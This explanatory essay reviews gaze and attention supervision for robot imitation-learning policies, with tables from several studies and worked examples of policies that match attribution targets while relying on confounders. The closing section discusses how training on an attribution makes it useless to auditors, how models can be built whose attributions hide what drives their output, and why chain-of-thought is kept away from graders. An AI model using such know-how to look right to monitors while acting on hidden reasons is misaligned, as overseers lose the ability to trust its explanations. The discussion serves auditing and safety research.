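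*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* addresses the problem without gaze. It trains the policy against an adversary so that the policy's internal features contain less information about the previous action. This worked well on six control tasks in which the policy receives measurements such as positions and speeds. With images, the improvement was not significant, and the paper leaves causal confusion in image-based control as an open question.

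## Does it improve robot manipulation?

In robot manipulation, an action can depend on a very small part of the image, such as the button on a rice cooker or the spot where the gripper should close. Vision-language-action models can easily miss such details because of how they process images.

### A few patches out of hundreds

If a model divides each camera image into a grid of 16 × 16 patches and spreads its attention evenly, a button that fills one patch gets 0.4% of the attention. Because the button is always in the same place on the cooker, a policy can also reach a low action error by steering towards the cooker's large body and still press slightly to one side of the button.

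*A³-VLA* (2026) shows the problem in two models that have to select a particular playing card. In both, attention from the instruction to the image misses the relevant region. The paper argues that training on actions alone lets the attention learned in pretraining drift, so the model memorises movements instead of connecting the instruction with the object. This would be consistent with the robot that Xing and colleagues studied, which based its actions on the camera viewpoint and ignored the instruction.

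### Eighteen tasks on a real robot

Pani and colleagues trained π0.5, a pretrained vision-language-action model, with and without their gaze loss. Both versions trained on the same demonstrations for 40,000 steps. They then ran each version 100 times on each of 18 tasks. Half of the trials used the same kind of scene as the demonstrations. The other half kept the same instruction but changed the scene, for example by moving objects, altering the appearance of nearby ones or adding new distractors.

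| Task | Familiar scene, no gaze | Familiar scene, gaze | Changed scene, no gaze | Changed scene, gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place a cup on a plate | 50% | 74% | 28% | 54% |
| Open a rice cooker | 68% | 82% | 42% | 60% |
| Move a tennis ball between containers | 18% | 38% | 12% | 18% |
| Place an inverted test tube on a stand | 52% | 60% | 32% | 32% |
| Hit a nail with a hammer | 74% | 74% | 50% | 56% |
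| Average of all 18 tasks | 55.8% | 66.8% | 40.3% | 50.3% |

The average success rate rose from 48.1% to 58.6%, and all 18 tasks improved, by between 3 and 25 points. With 100 trials per version, chance could plausibly explain a difference of less than about 14 points on a task with a success rate near 50%, and most of the gains are smaller than that. But improvement on all 18 tasks would be very unlikely if the two versions were equally good. Pani and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so we can't tell how much luck in training affected the results.

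They also say that gaze helps most when a task depends on small objects, contact points or target regions. The results only partly support this. The gain was 16 points for opening the rice cooker and 13 for putting a pill in a pill case, but it was also 14 for moving a book and 12 for putting a towel in a basket. Turning a stove knob gained only 8 points. Placing a cup on a plate gained 25, while placing a cup in a container gained 7.

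### Similar gains in familiar and changed scenes

With the gaze loss, average success rose by 11.0 points in the familiar scenes and by 10.0 in the changed ones. The gain was larger in the changed scenes for eight tasks, smaller for eight and equal for two. Changing the scene lowered success by 15.5 points without the gaze loss and by 16.5 points with it, so the gaze loss did not make the policy less sensitive to the changes.

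If the loss worked mainly by stopping the policy from relying on confounders, we would expect a larger gain in the changed scenes than in the familiar ones, because confounders are more likely to mislead the policy there. Locating the cup more accurately would help in both, so better visual grounding explains the results at least as well. The two explanations are hard to separate completely, because even in a familiar scene a robot's small errors can take it into situations that the demonstrations do not cover.

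The changed scenes are also a weak test for confounders. The published results combine all kinds of change, and no task has a known misleading feature like the number printed on the Atari screen. A stronger test would place the same irrelevant object beside the cup in every demonstration, then move it during testing.

### Real gaze compared with other targets

On six of the tasks, Pani and colleagues also trained policies with other attention targets. The estimated gaze in this table comes from GLC, a network that predicts where a person would look in a first-person video.

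| Attention target | Average success on six tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5% |
| Real gaze | 73.5% |
| Estimated gaze | 67.2% |
| Centre of the image | 55.5% |
| Uniform | 49.5% |

These six tasks respond unusually well to gaze. Their average gain is 14.0 points, compared with 8.8 for the other twelve.

Estimated gaze provides 7.7 of the 14 points gained with real gaze, and it beats training without a gaze loss on all six tasks. People without an eye tracker could therefore use an estimator on recordings they already have. Real gaze adds another 6.3 points, more than chance would normally produce in 600 trials per version. The operator's gaze may contain information about the decision that the video does not. Or the estimator, GLC, may be less accurate on images from a robot's cameras because it was trained on human first-person video, in which case a better estimator could close the gap.

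The central and uniform targets both did worse than no gaze loss, so the content of the target clearly matters here. In visual question answering, by contrast, Shrestha and colleagues found that random targets worked as well as human ones. However, a uniform target is an easy control to beat. Pani and colleagues did not test a harder one, such as gaze from a different demonstration of the same task.

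### The choice of penalty weight

The gain depends heavily on λ, the weight of the gaze loss. On the same six tasks, average success was 73.5% with λ = 0.001, 58.0% with 0.01 and 38.0% with 10. A weight ten times too large removed the whole gain, whereas Ross and colleagues found that a tenfold error made little difference to their classifier. Pani and colleagues did not test values below 0.001, so the best value could be lower.

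The paper does not explain how the weight λ was chosen, and the results for λ = 0 and λ = 0.001 are also the ones reported in the main experiment. If 0.001 was picked because it did best in these trials, the main result includes some selection bias. The bias is probably small, because picking the highest-scoring of three equally good settings would typically add only a point or two over 600 trials, and 0.001 leads the next best weight by 15.5 points. The twelve tasks outside this comparison also improved, by 8.8 points on average.

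The researchers may also have carried the weight over from earlier work. Two of them, Pani and Yang, had tried the same three weights in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (March 2026). In simulation, average success was 90.8% with a weight of 0.001, 82.2% with 0.01 and 41.6% with 10, compared with 82.0% without the loss.

### Synthetic gaze in simulation

Pani and Yang had no eye-tracking data for their robot recordings, so they used GLC to generate the gaze maps. They averaged these maps over neighbouring frames, including later ones, much as GABRIL does. They trained π0, the predecessor of π0.5. This table gives average success on two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO and ALOHA-Sim, over three random seeds after 30,000 training steps.

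| Benchmark | No gaze loss | Synthetic gaze |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 85.9% | 95.5% |
| LIBERO-Object | 91.7% | 97.3% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 84.3% | 92.6% |
| LIBERO-10 | 66.1% | 77.9% |
| ALOHA-Sim, transfer a cube | 72.5% | 77.5% |
| ALOHA-Sim, insert a peg | 15.0% | 18.8% |

The version without gaze was still improving quickly when training stopped. Its average on LIBERO rose from 68.8% to 82.0% during the last 10,000 steps. Longer training might therefore have narrowed the gap, although the gap had been growing until then.

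The gain on LIBERO-Spatial, where the robot picks up a bowl from ten different locations, is also uneven. Success rose from 50% to 100% when the bowl was next to the plate, which accounts for about half of the gain. Success did not change at four other locations. It fell from 100% to 91.3% when the bowl was on a cookie box, and from 80% to 73.3% when it was in a drawer. In one failed attempt, the gripper missed the bowl in the drawer and the arm carried on with the rest of the movement. Pani and Yang suggest that more accurate gaze maps might help.

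They tested several variations on the same benchmark:

| Training | Average success |
|---|---|
| No gaze loss | 85.9% |
| GLC gaze, loss on the last layer | 95.5% |
| GLC gaze, loss on the average of all layers | 87.0% |
| GLC tuned on human gaze | 94.8% |
| Gaze from DeepGaze | 86.3% |
| Uniform target | 57.1% |
| Image blurred away from the estimated gaze | 78.5% |

(The per-location results for DeepGaze average 87.4%, not the 86.3% that the paper prints.)

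DeepGaze also predicts where people look, but from a single frame instead of a video clip, and it gave almost no gain. This suggests that a useful target has to follow the progress of the task. Applying the loss to all layers instead of the last one also removed most of the benefit, even with the same gaze maps. A new user would therefore have to get both the gaze model and the choice of layers right.

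Pani and Yang recorded the gaze of people watching videos of the simulated tasks and trained the estimator, GLC, further on those recordings, but average success was slightly lower than with the original GLC. Human data alone therefore does not guarantee a better target. This doesn't contradict the advantage of real gaze on the physical robot, because these people were watching and not controlling the arm.

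Blurring the image away from the estimated gaze lowered success below the baseline, so the policy needs some information from places a person would not look. Pani and Yang mention examples such as the shape of the table and the surfaces that support the objects. A policy trained with a weak attention loss can still use this information, which may be one reason the smallest weight works best.

The uniform target did badly overall, but it raised success from 50% to 70.7% when the bowl was next to the plate, the location that accounted for half of the main gain. So some of the improvement there may come from disturbing what the original policy had learned rather than from the gaze.

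Pani and Yang also changed the conditions during testing. The gain on LIBERO-Spatial stayed between 8 and 12 points throughout:

| Test condition | No gaze loss | Synthetic gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 85.9% | 95.5% |
| Different lighting | 77.2% | 89.1% |
| Camera noise | 82.1% | 91.3% |
| Reworded instructions | 79.1% | 89.9% |
| One camera image blank | 56.3% | 64.3% |

As on the real robot, the gaze loss produced a better policy in general, with little extra protection against change.

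The paper also reports that success on a real robot rose from 32% to 44% for placing a cube on a plate, from 64% to 72% for placing a cup in a container, and from 30% to 40% for collecting several cups. However, it does not give the number of trials, and its supplement states that the researchers had not yet tested the method on a physical robot. The later experiments by Pani and colleagues are therefore much better evidence.

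Both papers repeated their tests with OpenVLA, a model with a different design. Average success rose from 68.5% to 74.2% in simulation with synthetic gaze, and from 45.2% to 55.7% on six real tasks with human gaze. The benefit evidently extends to more than one family of models.

### Demonstrators who mark and name what matters

Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, ask the demonstrator to indicate the relevant features directly. The method has four steps:

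1. The demonstrator sticks small printed markers on relevant objects and names relevant objects aloud while controlling the robot. A camera tracks the markers, and a segmentation model finds the objects named.
2. The software removes the markers from the recorded images and blacks out everything except the relevant objects.
3. An encoder learns to turn these images into a short list of features, some of which have to match the marker positions. A policy learns the expert's actions from the features at the same time.
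4. A second encoder learns to produce the same features from the complete images, so the robot needs no markers or speech when it works alone.

CIVIL supervises the policy's features instead of its attributions, but for the same purpose as explanation supervision. Unlike a gaze map, a marker also gives the object's position as a value the policy can use.

The second step hides confounders from the policy, but the fourth can reintroduce them. In one task, a yellow cup always stands behind the red button the robot has to press. The second encoder could learn to locate the button from the cup and still produce the right features for every demonstration. Dai and colleagues can prevent this with play data, their term for optional extra recordings of other arrangements that include the relevant objects and positions but no expert actions.

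CIVIL was tested on four real tasks with planted confounders. One was the button task. In another, the robot had to stir vegetables or scoop meat, and the demonstrations always included a tomato can with the vegetables and a sauce bottle with the meat. In the other two, it had to pick up a cup that always stood behind a bowl during the demonstrations, and pull a bowl that always contained a toy eggplant. These associations no longer held in the tests. After 10 or 20 demonstrations per task, CIVIL succeeded more often than two alternative methods, including when the target was in a part of the table where the robot had never seen it.

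One alternative, Task-VIOLA, received the outlines of the relevant objects but succeeded in less than 15% of the tests on every task. Dai and colleagues note that it also extracts features from the complete image, which may include the confounders. It also has to find the objects again while the robot is working, and this often failed when the gripper touched them. Giving a policy the relevant objects is therefore not enough if it can still use the rest of the image. These experiments did not include plain behaviour cloning, so they don't show how much the planted confounders would have harmed an ordinary policy.

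In one simulated task, the demonstrations had a red block on the left or right of a table, and the tests also put it in the middle. With 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always picked up the block from the middle, while every other method succeeded less than 20% of the time. But CIVIL had also trained on play data with labelled block positions in random arrangements, which probably included the middle, and most of the other methods had not. In another simulated task, a light bulb determined whether the robot should open a drawer or move a sliding door. Dai and colleagues mention no play data for this task. CIVIL learned it from 40 demonstrations, but behaviour cloning also did well, and they report a significant advantage for CIVIL only over the other four methods.

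Unlike the gaze experiments, the user study compared both methods with equal teaching time. Ten people taught a robot to place a cup under a coffee machine. In five minutes, they gave about 11 ordinary demonstrations, or about 9 with markers and speech. Dai and colleagues then trained each method on about seven minutes of the combined data. CIVIL succeeded in over 77% of the tests and behaviour cloning in about 40%. The exact difference is uncertain because the tests covered only nine arrangements with three training runs, and eight of the ten people had used robots before. The result is still good evidence that spending a few seconds marking objects can help more than giving another demonstration.

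CIVIL relies on the demonstrator to identify everything that matters. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that people may forget a relevant object or name an irrelevant one. CIVIL would black out a forgotten object, so the policy could not learn to use it. A gaze loss with a small weight tolerates such omissions better, because the policy can still learn from places where the operator did not look.

### Targets from the robot's own movement

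A robot recording already contains some information about which object matters, because the robot usually touches it. *A³-VLA* uses this to create attention targets without an annotator or an eye tracker. The software finds the moment of contact, for example from the gripper's state, and marks patches that were still before that moment and change after it. A segmentation model then tracks the marked region through the recording. The attention loss for the target object is

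L = [ max(0, η − Σ_j S_j) ]², summed over the patches j in the marked region

where S_j is the attention on patch j and η is a minimum share. Once the region receives that share, the loss is zero and the model can distribute the rest of its attention freely.

On the simulated benchmark VLABench, this method raised the average success rate of π0 from 47% to 64%. The rate rose from 54% to 82% for selecting a playing card, but only from 60% to 66% for tasks with fruit. The training also includes a similar loss for the robot's arm and another that brings the features of the target object closer to those of the instruction, so these results do not isolate the effect of attention on the target.

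The method can identify what the robot handles but not everything that determines its action. In the light bulb task, for example, the robot must choose between the drawer and the door based on the bulb, which it never touches. Contact would therefore mark the drawer or the door but not the bulb, although an operator would probably look at it.

Shi, Mahdavian and colleagues (2026) point out in *MOSAIC* that methods based on gaze or target objects rarely guide attention towards obstacles the robot must avoid. They calculate the distance between points along the arm and the objects around it, over a period before and after each frame, and give objects that come close to the arm more weight in the attention target and distant ones none. MOSAIC raised success by 5.1% in cluttered scenes and by 9.7% under visual changes, but it also gives the model object masks and depth information, so the attention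 loss may account for only part of the gain.

Gaze supervision could even make collisions more likely. If the operator watches the cup and uses peripheral vision to steer the arm around a bottle, training the model to match the operator's gaze would shift its attention from the bottle to the cup.

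## Can a policy match the target and still act for the wrong reason?

A policy can match its attribution target perfectly and still depend almost entirely on a confounder. The best argument against this worry is the robustness proof by Banayeeanzade and colleagues. Its steps show the properties a policy would need for a match with human gaze to guarantee that it acts for the right reasons.

### A proof about policies that see only gaze

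The proof divides the policy into two parts. An image encoder ψ turns the observation o into features, and an action predictor f turns the features into an action, so π(o) = f(ψ(o)). A gaze generator φ turns the same features into a gaze map g. The proof makes two assumptions:

- Changing the confounders does not change the expert's gaze, so P(g | do(s, t)) = P(g | do(s, t′)).
- The gaze generator reproduces the expert's map exactly and is invertible, so the map determines the features: ψ(o) = φ⁻¹(g).

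Substituting φ⁻¹(g) for the features gives π(o) = f(φ⁻¹(g)), so the action depends on the observation only through the gaze map. Since switching the dashboard lamp doesn't affect the driver's gaze, it can't affect the action either, which is what robustness means here.

The proof is valid, but the policy it describes can't drive, because the gaze map can be the same for a red light and a green one. Invertibility therefore removes the colour of the light along with the lamp. Banayeeanzade and colleagues accept that φ will not be invertible in practice and use the proposition as inspiration for their loss, not as a guarantee.

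The gaze generator in GABRIL takes the absolute value of every activation and averages over the channels, which discards each activation's sign and how activation is distributed across channels. Suppose the grid cell over the traffic light has two channels. Activations of 3 and 1 have the same average as activations of 1 and 3, so the encoder can use one pattern for red and the other for green without changing the map, which lets the policy match the gaze and still obey the light.

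But the encoder can represent the lamp in the same way. If an activation is +2 when the lamp is on and −2 when it is off, its absolute value is the same in both cases. A cell in a late convolutional layer responds to a large part of the image, so the cell over the traffic light may also receive information from the dashboard. The gaze loss is the same whether the hidden information is about the light or the lamp.

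### What a constraint on explanations rules out

A second argument for explanation supervision comes from learning theory. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2023) shows that explanations can reduce the number of examples a learner needs by ruling out models that would otherwise fit the data.

Let H be the set of all models the learner could choose, and H_τ the subset whose average violation of the explanation constraint is at most τ. The learner picks the model in H_τ that makes the fewest errors on n labelled examples. Slightly simplified, its error on new data is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

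err(h) ≤ err(h*) + 2·R_n(H_τ) + 2·√( ln(4/δ) / 2n )

where h* is the best model in H_τ. R_n is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of models can fit random labels. (The full bound also allows for the learner checking the constraint on only a limited number of examples.) A smaller set is worse at fitting noise, so the constraint lowers R_n. But if the most accurate model violates the constraint, a small τ excludes it and err(h*) rises. This can happen when an expert forgets to mark something important.

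For linear models, Pukdee and colleagues work out the size of the benefit. The constraint limits the angle between the model's weights and those of a reference model to τ. With d features and inputs spread evenly over a sphere, it multiplies the usual bound on R_n by

p·sin τ + (1 − p)/2, where p = erf( √(d/2)·sin τ )

and erf is the standard error function. With 100 features and an angle of 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, the factor is 0.21. Since R_n shrinks with the square root of n, the constrained learner needs only about 1/22 as many examples for the same bound on R_n. The last term in the error bound does not improve, so the total saving is smaller.

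The requirement is stricter for a neural network with one hidden layer, where the constraint keeps the network's input gradient within τ of a reference network's gradient. This excludes networks whose hidden nodes switch on at different boundaries from the reference network's, unless those nodes have very small weights. With m hidden nodes and a total output weight of at most B, the new bound improves on the standard one only if τ < 2B/(3m). For B = 10 and m = 100, the gradient must be within about 0.067 of the reference. A less precise explanation might still help, but this result doesn't show that it would.

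Across the experiments, explanations helped mainly when labels were scarce. In a linear regression task, the exact gradient gave the learner every slope, so only a constant was left to learn, and error fell sharply. Two more realistic tests used text datasets, with explanations from simple keyword rules, such as treating "delicious" as a sign of a positive review. Pukdee and colleagues' method, which also learns from unlabelled examples, did best in most settings. In the neural network regression, models trained by adding the explanation constraint to the loss, as most methods in this field do, satisfied it less well on new data than models trained with their method.

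The theory does not cover the broken lamp, because the bound concerns new data from the same source as the training data. In the car's recordings, the lamp always agrees with the light, so a policy that follows the lamp also has a low error. If the model is a weighted sum, a constraint on the lamp's gradient excludes that policy. The gradient is then w2 for every input, so forcing it to zero on the recorded frames forces it to zero everywhere. A neural network's gradient can vary between inputs, so the neural network result needs the constraint to hold almost everywhere, but the car's recordings include no red light with a dark lamp.

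### A lamp with no gradient

A small change to the car shows how a policy can exploit this gap. Let x2 again be +1 when the lamp is on and −1 when it is off, and let the logit for braking be

z = 4(3·x2 − x2³)/2

With the lamp on, z is 4 and the car brakes with probability 0.98. With the lamp off, z is −4 and the probability is 0.02. The traffic light has no effect at all. Yet the gradient with respect to the lamp is

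∂z/∂x2 = 6 − 6·x2²

which is zero at both +1 and −1. The curve is steep between the two values and flat exactly where the recordings lie. The penalty that Ross and colleagues introduced is therefore zero on every frame, although the policy depends entirely on the lamp.

A target that rewards attribution on the traffic light does not solve the problem. If we add 0.01·x1 to the logit, where x1 is the light, the gradients become 0.01 for the light and 0 for the lamp. All the attribution is then on the light, and the policy gets a perfect score on the cosine loss. But at a red light with a failed lamp, the probability that the car brakes is still only 0.02.

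The recordings contain no lamp that is half on, so training on them does not discourage such a curve. The gradient penalty even encourages it, because the policy can reduce the penalty by flattening the curve at +1 and −1 while still relying on the lamp.

### Why gradient penalties need smooth models

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, produced a similar failure in a trained network. They trained a three-layer network on points with a horizontal and a vertical coordinate, and penalised its gradient with respect to the vertical coordinate, which was supposed to be irrelevant. The boundary between the classes became almost vertical at every training point but curved between them, so moving a point up or down could still change its class. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary.

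They also proved that in a Gaussian process, changing the irrelevant feature can still change the output even if the gradient for that feature is exactly zero at every training example. A Gaussian process is a flexible way of fitting functions in which a length scale controls how quickly the output can change. The guaranteed minimum change in the output shrinks only if the function is very smooth. In a neural network, an engineer can usually impose smoothness only on the whole model, which also makes it less sensitive to the features it needs. A driving policy, for example, has to react strongly when a few pixels turn from green to red.

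Their alternative is to train the model to give the right answer when the irrelevant features change. The loss is

L = ℓ( f(x), y ) + α · max ℓ( f(x + ε ⊙ m), y ), over all ε with no component larger than κ

where the mask m selects the irrelevant features, κ is the largest allowed change and α sets the weight of the second term. For a red light with a lit lamp, κ = 2 includes the case where the lamp is dark. The policy with the curved response has a loss of 4.0 there, compared with 0.02 on the recorded frame, so training would penalise it heavily. With κ = 0.1, the lamp's value falls only to 0.9 and the policy still brakes with probability 0.98. The method therefore works only if κ is large enough to cover the changes the policy will meet.

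Heo and colleagues prove that this approach limits how much the irrelevant feature can change the output. The limit is proportional to the largest distance, measured along that feature, from any possible input to the nearest one where the model has a low loss. If training achieves a low loss over the whole range, this distance is zero and the feature has no effect. The result holds even if the rest of the model is not smooth.

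In practice, software has to search for the most harmful change and may miss it. The table shows accuracy on the worst group of test images, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Digits with a colour clue | Sugar beet leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Random changes | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Search for harmful changes | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
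| Search and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

Half of each digit image was a colour clue that indicated the correct answer in training and a wrong answer in the test. The leaf images are photographs that Schramowski and colleagues took on agar, tested here with a uniform background. The search does better than the gradient penalty on all three datasets, but on the digits both do much worse than the combination.

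A simple calculation by Heo and colleagues suggests why randomly changing the irrelevant features is not enough when there are many of them. Suppose D irrelevant features all equal the correct answer, and one relevant feature equals it plus noise with variance 1/K. A linear model trained with these changes gives the relevant feature a weight of K/(K + D). With K = 10, this is 0.91 for one irrelevant feature and 0.09 for a hundred. In the digit images, half of the pixels are irrelevant.

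The gradients of the digit networks also show how misleading an attribution can be. The gradient penalty shrank the gradients on the digits as well as on the colour clue, so comparing only the gradients on the clue overstates how well the penalty worked. The median gradient on the clue was 0.0023 after training with the penalty and 6.7 with a robust method that calculates guaranteed bounds. Relative to the gradient on the digit, however, the gradient on the clue was smaller with the robust method, at 0.05 compared with 0.26 for the penalty.

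Many photographs of harmless skin lesions include a coloured patch, so a model can learn to treat a missing patch as a sign of cancer. The gradient penalty raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but lowered accuracy on cancerous lesions from 79.6% to 63.2%, a drop that average accuracy does not show. Combining the search with the penalty gave 69.6% on harmless lesions without a patch and 70.4% on cancerous ones.

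These results are good evidence for training on altered inputs, but the validation images in the digit experiment also had misleading colours, so the researchers could choose settings that worked when the clue was wrong. Most engineers don't have that advantage. The search takes extra computation, and the method with guaranteed bounds works poorly on large networks.

### Attention on the right patch

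Attention has a different weakness. In a vision-language-action model, each image patch starts as a list of numbers that describes only that patch, but every layer mixes in information from other patches. Suppose the early layers copy the lamp's state, x2, into the traffic light's list, which becomes (x1, x2). If the last layer then attends only to the traffic light's patch and outputs z = 4·x2, the attention map matches the driver's gaze perfectly even though the car's action depends on the lamp.

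In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) found signs of this in a language model that classifies film reviews. They trained its last-layer attention to match words marked as reasons for the verdict, then checked the result with attribution methods they had not trained on, most of which take account of every layer. The table shows how well each attribution ranked the marked words above the others. A random order would score 50.

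| Attribution | No marked words | Trained on last-layer attention | Forced to match on attention rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
| Input gradient × input | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 87.9 |
| DecompX | 57.5 | 57.8 | 81.3 |

In the middle column, the trained attribution improves by 43 points while the others barely change, except for a small rise in ALTI. A layer-by-layer check found that only the top layer's attention had changed. Raising the last-layer attention match further, to 87.6, left DecompX at 56.8. The researchers conclude that the model satisfies the loss in the top layer and still uses other words in the lower layers, which the loss doesn't constrain.

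The last column shows a model trained on attention rollout, which combines the attention of all the layers, with a required match close to the best achievable. This time every attribution moved towards the marked words, so what the model depends on probably did change. But its average F1 score on four other review datasets fell to 88.1, compared with 90.1 without the marked words and 91.0 with training on last-layer attention.

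The small gain in accuracy therefore came with little sign of better reasons, and the model whose reasons seemed better did worse. This may be because the unmarked words also contain useful evidence. Ferreira and colleagues tested only one language model on one kind of task, so robot policies may behave differently. Still, Pani and colleagues also apply their loss to attention in a late layer. In Pani and Yang's earlier simulations, spreading such a loss over all the layers removed most of its benefit.

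### The right region for the wrong reason

Even a faithful attribution can't reveal a confounder that lies inside the region experts marked. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested this with chest X-rays on which experts had drawn boxes around the areas that showed pneumonia. The images came from two camera positions, and 90% of the pneumonia patients in the training data were photographed from the same one. The test data reversed this association.

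The camera position changes how the lungs look, as well as the shoulders and the rest of the torso, so part of the confounder is inside the box. The table shows how well four networks ranked patients with pneumonia above those without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It also shows how much of the networks' input-gradient attribution overlapped the boxes.

| Training | Ranking of patients | Overlap with the boxes |
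|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 |

GradMask penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores outside the box. It had the best overlap but did no better than guessing. ActDiff, which does not train an attribution, makes the network's features for the whole image similar to its features for a copy with the pixels outside the box shuffled. It had the best ranking of the four and the lowest overlap. (A network trained without the misleading association scored 0.76.)

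The experiment shows that overlap is a poor way to choose between these networks, but an overlap of 0.17 is still too low to show what would happen with a near-perfect match. Viviano and colleagues suggest that ActDiff's network learned useful patterns inside the boxes and then responded to similar patterns elsewhere. Attribution outside the box may therefore be harmless, and some attribution inside it may be misplaced.

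The result was different when the confounder was in a separate part of the image. In a test where networks counted crosses in artificial images, a small square in a bottom corner gave away the answer, and networks with better overlap also gave better answers.

The robot that Xing and colleagues studied could fail in the same way as the X-ray networks, because it had tied its actions to the camera viewpoint. The viewpoint changes the apparent shape of every object, including the one the robot should pick up, so a policy could keep all its attention on the correct cup and still infer the camera's position from the angle of the cup's rim.

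### Testing the reason by changing it

Switching the lamp and the traffic light separately tests a policy's reasons without relying on any attribution. The table gives the probability of braking for four policies, all of which brake at a red light with the lamp on.

| Policy | Lamp gradient in the recordings | Red, lamp on | Red, lamp off | Green, lamp on | Green, lamp off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
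| Follows the light, weights (4, 0) | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Uses both, weights (2, 2) | 2 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Curved response to the lamp | 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Always brakes | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The gradient with respect to the lamp is the same for the policy that follows the light and the one with the curved response, but switching the lamp at a red light immediately shows the difference. Detecting the policy that always brakes requires changing the light.

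In the confounded Atari games, researchers could pause the game, change only the printed number and see whether the policy's action probabilities change. This would separate reliance on the number from general skill. They would still need to run the policy through whole games to find out how much any remaining reliance matters, because small errors can accumulate.

The altered image must be realistic, because the choice of replacement can change the conclusion, as it did with the sugar beet leaves. Simulators avoid much of this problem because they can redraw the scene with the lamp off. They can also test for the copycat problem by producing the same current scene after different earlier movements, which masking a single image cannot do.

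An intervention only tests a confounder that someone has thought of. Attribution methods that were not used in training can help suggest candidates. Integrated gradients, for example, adds up the gradient along a path between two inputs instead of measuring it at a single input. Along the path from lamp off to lamp on, it attributes the curved policy's entire logit change of 8 to the lamp. Methods that hide parts of the image and record the output would also detect the copied lamp state in the attention example, because hiding the lamp would change the action.

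Chen and colleagues use an attribution of this kind during training. It needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so a dependence is harder to hide by moving information between layers. But once the attribution is used in training, it no longer provides an independent check on the trained model.

### What a trained attribution is worth to an auditor

An auditor examining a heat map wants to know how likely the same map would be if the policy were using the wrong evidence. In a hypothetical example without explanation supervision, the map highlights the traffic light in 90% of policies that use the light and 20% of those that use the lamp. An auditor who starts out undecided should then be 82% confident that a policy with such a map uses the light. If training on the map raises the two rates to 98% and 90%, the auditor should be only 52% confident. Training may have produced more policies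 that use the light, but the map is now almost useless for identifying them.

A close match after training is weak evidence that the policy acts for the right reasons, even when the match holds on new images. Ying and colleagues found that agreement with human marks was associated with correct answers only when the attributions were also faithful, and training on an attribution can make it less faithful. People can also deliberately build a model whose attributions hide what its output depends on.

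A similar problem arises with a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that it hides this text from automated graders during reinforcement learning. Developers of driving and robot policies could likewise keep at least one attribution method out of the training loss. They would also have to avoid using it to choose λ or to pick among trained models, because repeated selection favours policies that happen to look right by that method.
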